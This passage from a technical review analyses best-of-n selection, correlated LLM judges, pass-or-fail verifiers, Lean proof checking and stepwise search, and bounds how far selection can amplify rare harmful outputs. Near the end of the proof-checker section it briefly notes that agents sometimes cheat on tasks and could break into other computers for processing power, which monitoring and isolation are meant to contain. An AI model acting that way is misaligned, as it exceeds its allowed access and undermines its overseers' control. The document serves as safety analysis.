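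$$\text{expected true gain} = \rho\,E_n, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard bell-curve draws. At $n = 100$ with $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the gain from one judge is 1.77, as before.

Now average the scores of $m$ judges, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, whose errors correlate at $r$. As with reward-model ensembles, averaging removes only the part of the error that the judges don't share:

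$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m}.$$

Ten independent judges reduce the error variance to 0.1 and raise the gain to 2.39. If the judges' errors are correlated at $r = 0.6$, the variance falls only to 0.64 and the gain rises only to 1.96.

| Judges | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.07 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 1.96 |
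| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.98 |

The formula also applies when a model judges the same answer several times, where $r$ is the share of the error variance due to errors that recur in every verdict. Averaging the verdicts reduces random errors but not those caused by the model's misconceptions.

So far we have assumed that the error is independent of quality. A shared misconception is worse, because it raises the scores of bad answers in particular. If the error has variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with the true reward, $\rho$ falls from 0.71 to 0.5 and the gain of a single judge falls from 1.77 to 1.25.

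Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, provides data that can test the model. Perfect selection has $\rho = 1$, so a judge should capture a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that perfect selection would achieve. Landesberg measured both quantities for five judges choosing among four answers per prompt:

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of perfect gain |
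|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The fit is close, although the "true" scores in these data are a stand-in for quality. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt. In the main test, with 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 as the judge, the correlation over all answers was 0.47, but much of it came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was bad. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, and the judge captured only 21% of the possible gain. A developer who checked only the overall correlation would expect more than twice that gain.

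### How independent real judges are

The variance formula implies that $m$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$ are worth $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others.

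Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the Gaussian example. This made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

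Part of that 0.56 may come from errors in the benchmark. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and each of three judges independently made mistakes on another 4% of items, each judge would appear to err about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels for the small models and found it minor, but wrong labels matter far more for judges that are nearly always right.

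The number of effective judges is also a poor guide to which panel to use. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same benchmark, a majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. In the Gaussian model, one judge with an error variance of 0.2 is more accurate than ten judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2.

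### Self-judged selection on programs

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judged best-of-n. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests supplied the true reward. As n rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that the model judged correct rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

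Selection therefore had almost no benefit, but it did no measurable harm. When the model can't solve a problem, every program in the batch is wrong, and a larger batch only makes the judge more likely to accept one of them. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family still overstated the pass rate of its chosen programs by 38 percentage points at n = 16. Judges from other families made similar mistakes. Three judges, one of them from outside the Qwen family, unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

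To reduce false positives, Zhou has the judge write its own solution before it assesses the candidate. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same one. Its false-positive rate is then at most its own error rate on the problems the candidate got wrong. On school mathematics, writing a solution first reduced the false-positive rate from 72% to 1%.

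That result makes the method look better than it is, because the judge could reason at length and solved 93% of the problems, while the model that wrote the answers had to respond without reasoning and got about 20% right. With such a judge, a developer would do better to return the judge's own answer. On the programming problems, the method cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because the smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. So the method fails when the model can't solve the problem, which is when self-judging is hardest.

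Other results with language-model judges are more encouraging. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges chose among 4 to 40 answers to open-ended questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded their choices. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40, with no sign of a peak. The grader belongs to the same family as one of the judges, so shared preferences may account for some of the gain.

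### Comparing answers in pairs

Pointwise grades are coarse. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking for a direct comparison instead reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%, though some deliberately easy pairs inflate both shares of the gain.

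Comparing every pair is expensive, since 16 answers make 120 pairs. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, reduce the number with a tournament in which the model compares its own answers:

1. Match the answers at random, then add matches until each answer has had a minimum number.
2. In each match, have the model grade both answers from 1 to 10. The match counts for more if the grades are further apart.
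3. Rank the answers by their weighted share of wins.
4. Spend the remaining comparisons on answers that are close together in the ranking, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, and return the top answer.

A model can choose among 16 of its own answers by comparing them in pairs, using 32 comparisons or fewer, about a quarter of those possible. On programming and mathematics problems, this method improved accuracy by up to 10% over having the same model grade its answers one at a time. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a similar advantage for pairwise selection, 50% against 41%, when the candidates were of equal quality.

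Pairwise judging doesn't always beat pointwise grading. It did worse when Landesberg ran a full round of comparisons among four answers and accounted for the tokens used. High accuracy on pairs can also overstate accuracy on batches. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less reliable at picking the one sound result from several flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed one. At least part of this gap is expected, because a judge with an independent 90% chance of being right on each pair ranks the best answer above all five rivals only 59% of the time.

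Pairwise comparison mainly removes ties and inconsistent grading. If a misconception causes the model to score a wrong answer above a right one, the model will also pick the wrong answer in a direct comparison.

### Selection by confidence

A model's token probabilities give a score at almost no extra cost. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For an answer of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

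$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big),$$

where $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates on a few.

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, a more obvious choice, worked less well. It favoured answers that repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, since repetitive text is easy to predict. On one mathematics benchmark, self-certainty was the only one of the confidence measures whose results kept improving up to 64 samples.

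Self-certainty can also weight votes. Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank $k$ a vote of $(N-k+1)^p$. Suppose five samples, from most to least certain, give the answers 12, 15, 15, 18 and 18. Picking the most certain sample returns 12, and a majority vote ties between 15 and 18. With $p = 1$, the answer 12 gets 5 votes, 15 gets 7 and 18 gets 3, so 15 wins.

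The table gives accuracy in percent with 64 samples from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| First valid answer | 82.08 | 49.09 |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.90 | 56.70 |
| Majority vote | 90.99 | 63.40 |
| Weighted vote, $p = 1.2$ | 90.95 | 64.10 |

A model's confidence in a sample clearly helps predict whether the sample is correct, but agreement between samples is a better predictor, and combining the two adds little. Confidence is more useful where voting is impossible, as it is for programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. On programming problems, the sample the model was most confident in beat its single most predictable output.

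Confidence scores can also fail as n grows. Kang and colleagues averaged self-certainty over all samples with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest average. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64, probably because larger batches contain more answers that occur only once, and one of those can be chosen if its only sample has an inflated score.

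### Majority voting

As the number of samples grows, each final answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the base policy, so majority voting settles on the most probable answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that voting eventually fails whenever some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

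Suppose a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and otherwise gives one of many other answers. A vote among 100 samples picks the right answer about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never does.

Majority voting often backfires on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting backfired on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, whose accuracy was already close to chance. Agreement between samples, the entropy of the predictions, and the probability margin of the answer token all failed to identify those questions in advance. For the weaker model, higher agreement was not associated with higher accuracy.

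### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor's bound still holds when a model judges its own samples, because it requires only that the returned answer be one of n independent draws from the base policy. It therefore covers even the harm from mistakes that the model makes and then fails to notice.

Correlated errors determine how close a system comes to that limit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw and n = 100. The system selects an answer with that flaw if every judge overrates it.

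| How the judges score flawed answers | Chance of returning one |
|---|---|
| They always notice the flaw | 0% |
| The flaw has no effect on the score | 0.1% |
| Three judges each overrate half of them, independently | 1.2% |
| Three judges all overrate the same half | 4.9% |
| They overrate all of them | 9.5% |
| Upper bound | 10% |

Selection leaves a flaw at its base rate if the judge cannot detect it. The risk rises when flawed answers also look better than sound ones, as Zhou's wrong but convincing programs did. Using several independent judges then offers protection, but judges that all miss the same flaw protect no better than one.

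Majority voting stays far below the bound for rare harms, because a final answer with a one-in-a-million probability would have to appear many times in the same batch to win. An answer with a 40% probability can win every time, which makes it only 2.5 times as likely as before. If the most common answer is harmful, voting makes the harm nearly certain, though the base policy was already producing it often.

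Some systems have the model merge its samples into a new answer. Singh and colleagues compared their tournament with one such method, recursive self-aggregation, and found that repeated merging often lost correct solutions from the original batch. Merging also removes the guarantee that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. The merged text isn't one of the n draws, so it could be an answer that the base policy would almost never have written.

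## Proof checkers, unit tests and other pass-or-fail verifiers

Some verifiers give no score and only accept or reject an answer. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and the program either passes or fails. With such a verifier, a system can keep sampling until something passes:

1. Draw an answer from the base policy.
2. Run the verifier on it.
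3. If the answer passes, return it. Otherwise draw again, up to a limit of $k$ attempts.
4. If nothing passes, return nothing.

Apart from step 4, this is best-of-n with a score of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The likelihood-ratio cap is therefore at most $k$ and, as with tied top scores, levels off for large $k$. If a fraction $A$ of the base policy's answers pass, the system approaches a quantilizer with $q = A$ as $k$ grows, so no answer can become more than $1/A$ times as likely as under the base policy.

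### Finding a correct answer and returning one

Papers on repeated sampling often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For a problem on which each sample is correct with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it for many values of $k$ at once, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew $N$ samples per problem, counted the $C$ correct ones and averaged

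$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $N$ are all wrong. With one correct sample in ten, the formula puts pass@5 at 50%. Using 10% as the value of $p$ in the simpler formula would give 41%, and that method is too low on average.

A high pass@k is useful only if the system can tell which sample is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts wrong ones at rate $f$. Lu and colleagues' formula for sampling until a judge accepts covers this case. A rejection doesn't change the odds for the next attempt, so however many samples the system draws, an accepted answer is correct with probability

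$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

The chance of returning a correct answer within $k$ attempts is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that anything passes, $1-(1-A)^k$ with $A = p + f(1-p)$. The table shows the results for a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers:

| | $k = 100$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.02$: pass@k | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| $p = 0.02$: returns a correct answer | 64% | 67% | 67% |
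| $p = 0.02$: returns a wrong answer | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| $p = 0.001$: pass@k | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| $p = 0.001$: returns a correct answer | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| $p = 0.001$: returns a wrong answer | 61% | 91% | 91% |

On the harder problem, 10,000 samples almost certainly include a correct answer, yet the system returns a wrong one 91% of the time. The verifier passes 1% of wrong answers, which is enough to make them ten times as common as correct ones among the accepted answers. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 9,000.

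Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling. If the verifier rejects half of them, the ceiling at $p = 0.02$ drops from 67% to about 51%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the best outcome is to return nothing, which becomes less likely with every attempt. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 63%.

The ceiling applies to a fixed verifier, but a system can spend computation on better checking, for example by writing more tests. If a second set of tests caught 99% of the wrong answers that passed the first, the ceiling at $p = 0.001$ would rise from 9% to 91%. The second set must therefore catch mistakes that the first misses, and the same difficulty arises with several judges.

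### Repeated sampling in 2024

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming. They call pass@k "coverage", although it depends on the number of samples as well as the base policy. Pass@k rose steadily with more samples for nearly every model they tried. The small open model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive-programming problems in one set with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

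On any problem with $p$ above zero, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples $k$. The average failure rate over many problems falls more slowly because they differ so much in difficulty. Brown and colleagues found that $e^{a k^b}$, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$, usually described the average success rate well.

In mathematics, the benefit of drawing more samples depended heavily on the verifier. With Llama-3-8B on the MATH benchmark, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased pass@k from 82.9% to 98.44%. But Brown and colleagues had no automatic way to check solutions without the answer key. When they selected an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

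Even the automatic tests were unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same program, so a wrong program could pass by chance. For 35 of 122 programming problems with known solutions, supposedly correct solutions failed the tests. Llama-3-70B failed one of the school mathematics problems 10,000 times because the answer key was wrong.

The 56% figure also comes from using the same tests to accept programs and to measure success. A wrong program that passes then counts as a success, so the experiment can't reveal false positives.

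### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original unit tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They then used much larger sets of tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether the accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

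In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the larger set of tests.

Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that was correct rose almost linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy. For several weak models, that share was below the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of samples would have let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. The false positives also followed requested naming and formatting conventions less often than correct programs did.

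Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Their simplest model divides problems into easy and hard ones, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and a sample solves them with probability 0.87. For hard problems the probability is 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, which gives these chances of stopping at each attempt:

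| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Total with no limit | 71.6% | 28.4% |

From the third attempt on, the system is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. Nearly all the easy problems are solved by then, so a problem that gets that far is probably hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all.

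The measured results were similar. When a false positive was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. When the assumed harm was smaller, the limit varied widely, because the false-positive rate climbed quickly with more attempts for some models and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Current models are far stronger than the ones they tested, but a limit still applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

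In robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, larger batches made it rarer for the verifier to reject every candidate. When their noisy simulator served as a pass-or-fail safety filter, it rejected all of the first five candidates at 268 decisions. With 50 candidates, it accepted at least one at every decision. The number of unsafe choices rose with the number of candidates, but this count excludes decisions at which the filter rejected every candidate. Part of the rise may therefore come from decisions at which the filter accepted nothing in the smaller batch. They did not test whether stopping in those cases would have been safe.

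### Sound proof checkers

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. In that case $f = 0$, and the ceiling is 100% whenever the model has any chance of finding a correct answer. Stroebl and colleagues note that rejecting some correct answers is then a smaller problem, because the system can keep sampling.

Proof checkers for formal mathematics come closest to this ideal. In Lean, the most widely used in recent AI work, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a programming language, and a small program checks every step. More search can't make an accepted proof less likely to prove the formal statement. This holds for any search method, so the guarantee doesn't require independent samples or a likelihood-ratio cap.

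In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and OpenAI proved that it doesn't have to. For any positive viscosity, some smooth force acting in a bounded region for a limited time makes a fluid initially at rest reach unlimited speed in finite time, while its total energy stays bounded.

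According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The researchers moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean and checking it.

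The agents built on each other's work instead of drawing independent samples, so the bound of $k$ times the base probability doesn't apply. Lean was also used only at the end, whereas in repeated sampling the verifier checks every attempt. But the theorem is just as certain as if a single agent had proved it on the first try.

An unsound checker would be far less useful in a search this large. If one attempt in a million gave a correct proof and a referee accepted one wrong proof in 1,000, only about one accepted proof in 1,000 would be correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean check without trusting OpenAI.

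### What a proof checker does not cover

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, members examined a public formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Mirek Olšák proved in a few lines that, under its definitions, smooth solutions never exist and also never break down. Lean had worked correctly, but the definitions wrongly let a solution continue on an empty region of space, where the equations hold trivially.

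Writing a good formal statement requires many small decisions. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* is another public version of the problem. Its formula for divergence, which must be zero in an incompressible fluid, also returns zero wherever the flow is too jagged to have a derivative. Alone, this would let some impossible flows count as incompressible, so the file also requires the flow to be smooth.

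Many experts will read the statement of a Millennium Prize Problem, so one forum member was more worried about minor theorems that nobody examines closely. Repeated sampling increases the risk, because a long search for a proof of a faulty statement is likely to find the easy one that the fault allows.

A formal statement can also match the official problem without answering every question people have about it. OpenAI's theorem establishes alternatives C and D, both of which allow an outside force, so it doesn't by itself show that a fluid can break down without one.

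A valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe the usual procedure as a loop in which a model revises its Lean translation until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop requires the translation to follow the original argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ for $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

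Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean proof also uses a different argument to bound the effect of pressure, and it reaches a different bound. They don't say the paper is wrong, and the theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results can't rely on the Lean check. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own proof, which the Lean version follows only at some steps.

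Other properties of an accepted answer may go unchecked. A program can provably meet its specification and still leak private data if the specification doesn't mention privacy. The likelihood-ratio cap of $1/A$ applies to such flaws too, but it offers little protection on hard problems. If one attempt in a million passes, selection could make a flaw up to a million times as likely.

A proof checker examines only the finished proof, so it would accept a valid proof from an agent that had broken into another computer to get more processing power. Agents do sometimes cheat on tasks. OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and the company relied on monitoring and isolation to control what they did. Rejecting an answer doesn't undo any side effects of producing it, so 10,000 independent attempts have 10,000 times the expected side effects of one.

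## Selection at every step and over repeated rounds

The likelihood-ratio cap of n applies when a program selects once, among complete answers. Many systems select more than once. Some choose among several candidates for each sentence or reasoning step, and others train a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers and then apply best-of-n to the new model. In both cases the caps multiply, so several mild selections can amount to a very strong one.

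### How the caps multiply

Split an answer $y$ into $T$ segments, $s_1, \dots, s_T$. For each segment, the program draws $k$ continuations from the base policy, keeps the highest-scoring one and goes on from there. Given the text so far, no segment can become more than $k$ times as likely as under the base policy, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi(y) &= \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \\
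&\le \prod_{t=1}^{T} k\,\pi_0(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) = k^T\,\pi_0(y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The KL divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the average divergences of its segments, so it is at most $T\left(\log k - \frac{k-1}{k}\right)$.

With $k = 4$ and $T = 10$, the program writes each segment four times, so it generates about as many tokens as best-of-4.

| | Best-of-4, whole answers | Best-of-4 for each of ten segments |
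|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated, relative to one answer | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| KL bound (nats) | 0.64 | 6.4 |

Selecting among whole answers would take 1,600 samples to reach 6.4 nats and more than a million to reach the same cap. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of how hard a system optimizes.

How close a system comes to this worst-case cap depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a disaster requires ten bad choices in a row, one per segment, each with a base probability of one in four. The base policy produces the disaster about once in a million answers. If the bad choice always scores highest, best-of-4 on whole answers raises the chance to about four in a million. Best-of-4 on each segment makes each bad choice 68% likely and the disaster 2.2% likely, about 23,000 times the base rate.

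If the disaster is instead a single rare sentence that is equally unlikely whatever comes before it, selecting at every segment raises its probability only about fourfold. Stepwise selection is most dangerous when harm develops gradually through choices that are each fairly common.

A developer can keep the cap low by selecting less often. A total cap of 100, for example, allows best-of-10 at two points in the answer and no selection elsewhere.

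### Blockwise selection and controlled decoding

To select before an answer is complete, a program needs a score for unfinished text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a prefix scorer for this purpose. It predicts the average reward of the finished answer if the base policy writes the rest:

$$V(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[r(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big].$$

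They compared two ways to train the scorer. The first, adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, trains it to predict the final reward from every prefix of complete answers from the base policy. The second, CD-Q, trains it to match its own average prediction one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the answer. CD-Q can therefore learn from answers that the base policy didn't write.

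Their blockwise best-of-K then works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the base policy.
2. Score each continuation, together with the text before it, with the prefix scorer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring continuation and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the program keeps a continuation that ends the answer.

A user can start reading after the first block, whereas ordinary best-of-n must finish every candidate before showing anything. If the block is as long as the answer, the two methods are the same.

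In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used the length of the answer as the reward, so the proxy and true rewards were identical. Blockwise selection with $K = 6$ achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The two KL bounds match if an answer has about three blocks. For such an answer, blockwise selection takes less compute than best-of-50, but its cap is $6^3 = 216$, more than four times best-of-50's cap of 50.

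The results were less favourable when the reward was a learned model of helpfulness and harmlessness, or of summary quality. Blockwise selection beat several forms of reinforcement learning and preference training, but it didn't match best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. On test pairs of finished answers, the prefix scorers agreed with about 63% of human preferences, compared with 71% for the reward model.

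*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that blockwise methods with $K = 4$ achieved higher worst-case rewards than best-of-16. The blockwise methods were also more computationally efficient, but they optimized much harder. Answers had up to 256 tokens and were selected in blocks of 16, so a full-length answer involved 16 selections. For an answer of that length, the cap was $4^{16}$, about 4.3 billion, compared with 16 for best-of-16, and the KL bound was 10.2 nats compared with 1.8. Mudgal and colleagues had restricted their own comparisons to less than 10 nats because policies beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward model.

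### Guidance at every token

A program can also use the prefix scorer at every token. In the tokenwise version of controlled decoding, the probability of the next token $z$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(z \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\;e^{\lambda V(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, z)}.$$

ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) is also a token-level method, but it guides the choice with a heuristic score instead of a learned value function.

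An answer may have hundreds of tokens, so one might expect an enormous cap. With an exact prefix scorer, however, the cap doesn't grow with the number of tokens. Write $V_t$ for the score after $t$ tokens. Under the base policy, the average of $V_t$ over the next token is $V_{t-1}$, so the average of $e^{\lambda V_t}$ is at least $e^{\lambda V_{t-1}}$. It follows that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} &= \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\lambda V_t}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda V_t} \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big]} \\
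&\le \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{\lambda (V_t - V_{t-1})} = e^{\lambda (r(y) - V_0)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

All the intermediate scores cancel, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is at most $e^\lambda$ for an answer of any length, as it is for soft best-of-n on whole answers. Blockwise best-of-K has no such length-independent cap, even with an exact scorer, because it always takes the highest-scoring block, however small its lead.

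Errors in the scorer compound across tokens instead of canceling. If every score may be wrong by up to $\delta$, each token can multiply the cap by $e^{2\lambda\delta}$. With $\lambda = 3$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 200 tokens, the cap rises from about 20 to about 3 million.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied this build-up of errors for a closely related rule that multiplies each token's base probability by the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the possible endings of the answer. In one of their examples, the program has to avoid one of three equally likely tokens. If its scorer overrates one of the other two by 10%, the program chooses that token 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, this bias produces a total variation distance of about 0.55 from the intended distribution.

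In their remedy, VGB, the program either adds a token or deletes the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the base policy and the scores. If a partial answer was overrated, its continuations score lower than expected, and the program tends to back out of it. If the program runs long enough, it produces each complete answer in proportion to its base probability times $e^{\lambda r}$, even if the scores of partial answers are wrong, though those errors affect how long this takes. VGB then has the same cap as exact guidance, but it cannot correct errors in the reward for complete answers.

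Rohatgi and colleagues also explain why people use stepwise methods despite these problems. A target policy that makes each token at most twice as likely can make a whole answer of $H$ tokens $2^H$ times as likely. Sampling whole answers until one fits such a target can take about $2^H$ attempts, while a program guided by an exact scorer can produce one in a number of steps roughly proportional to $H$. So the same compounding that makes rare correct answers practical to find also weakens the guarantee against rare harmful ones.

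### Beam search with process reward models

For mathematics, the natural segment is one step of a solution. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores the complete solution. Early process reward models learned from human labels on individual steps. Newer ones often learn instead from scores computed by a program, which continues a partial solution many times from a given step and measures the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

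Beam search uses these scores to develop several partial solutions at once. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a version with $N$ candidates per step:

1. Draw $N$ first steps from the base policy.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
3. Keep the best $N/M$.
4. Draw $M$ continuations of each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to $N$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or the search has run for 40 rounds.
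6. Add up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

Its cap follows from counting copies. A particular first step $s_1$ appears $N\pi_0(s_1)$ times on average among the first draws. Even if every copy survives, the pair $s_1, s_2$ then appears at most $NM\,\pi_0(s_1, s_2)$ times on average. After $T$ steps,

$$\pi_{\text{beam}}(y) \le N\,M^{T-1}\,\pi_0(y).$$

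With $M = 1$, this cap is the same as for best-of-N, and with $N = M = k$ it is $k^T$. For a ten-step solution with $N = 256$, the cap is about 67 million if $M = 4$ and about 18 trillion if $M = 16$. Best-of-256 generates about as many tokens, but its cap is 256. Keeping more candidates with the same $M$ raises the cap only in proportion to $N$, while drawing more continuations from each survivor raises it at every step.

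### Accuracy under stronger search

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared beam search and best-of-n on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and beam search often ended up worse than best-of-n. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest ones.

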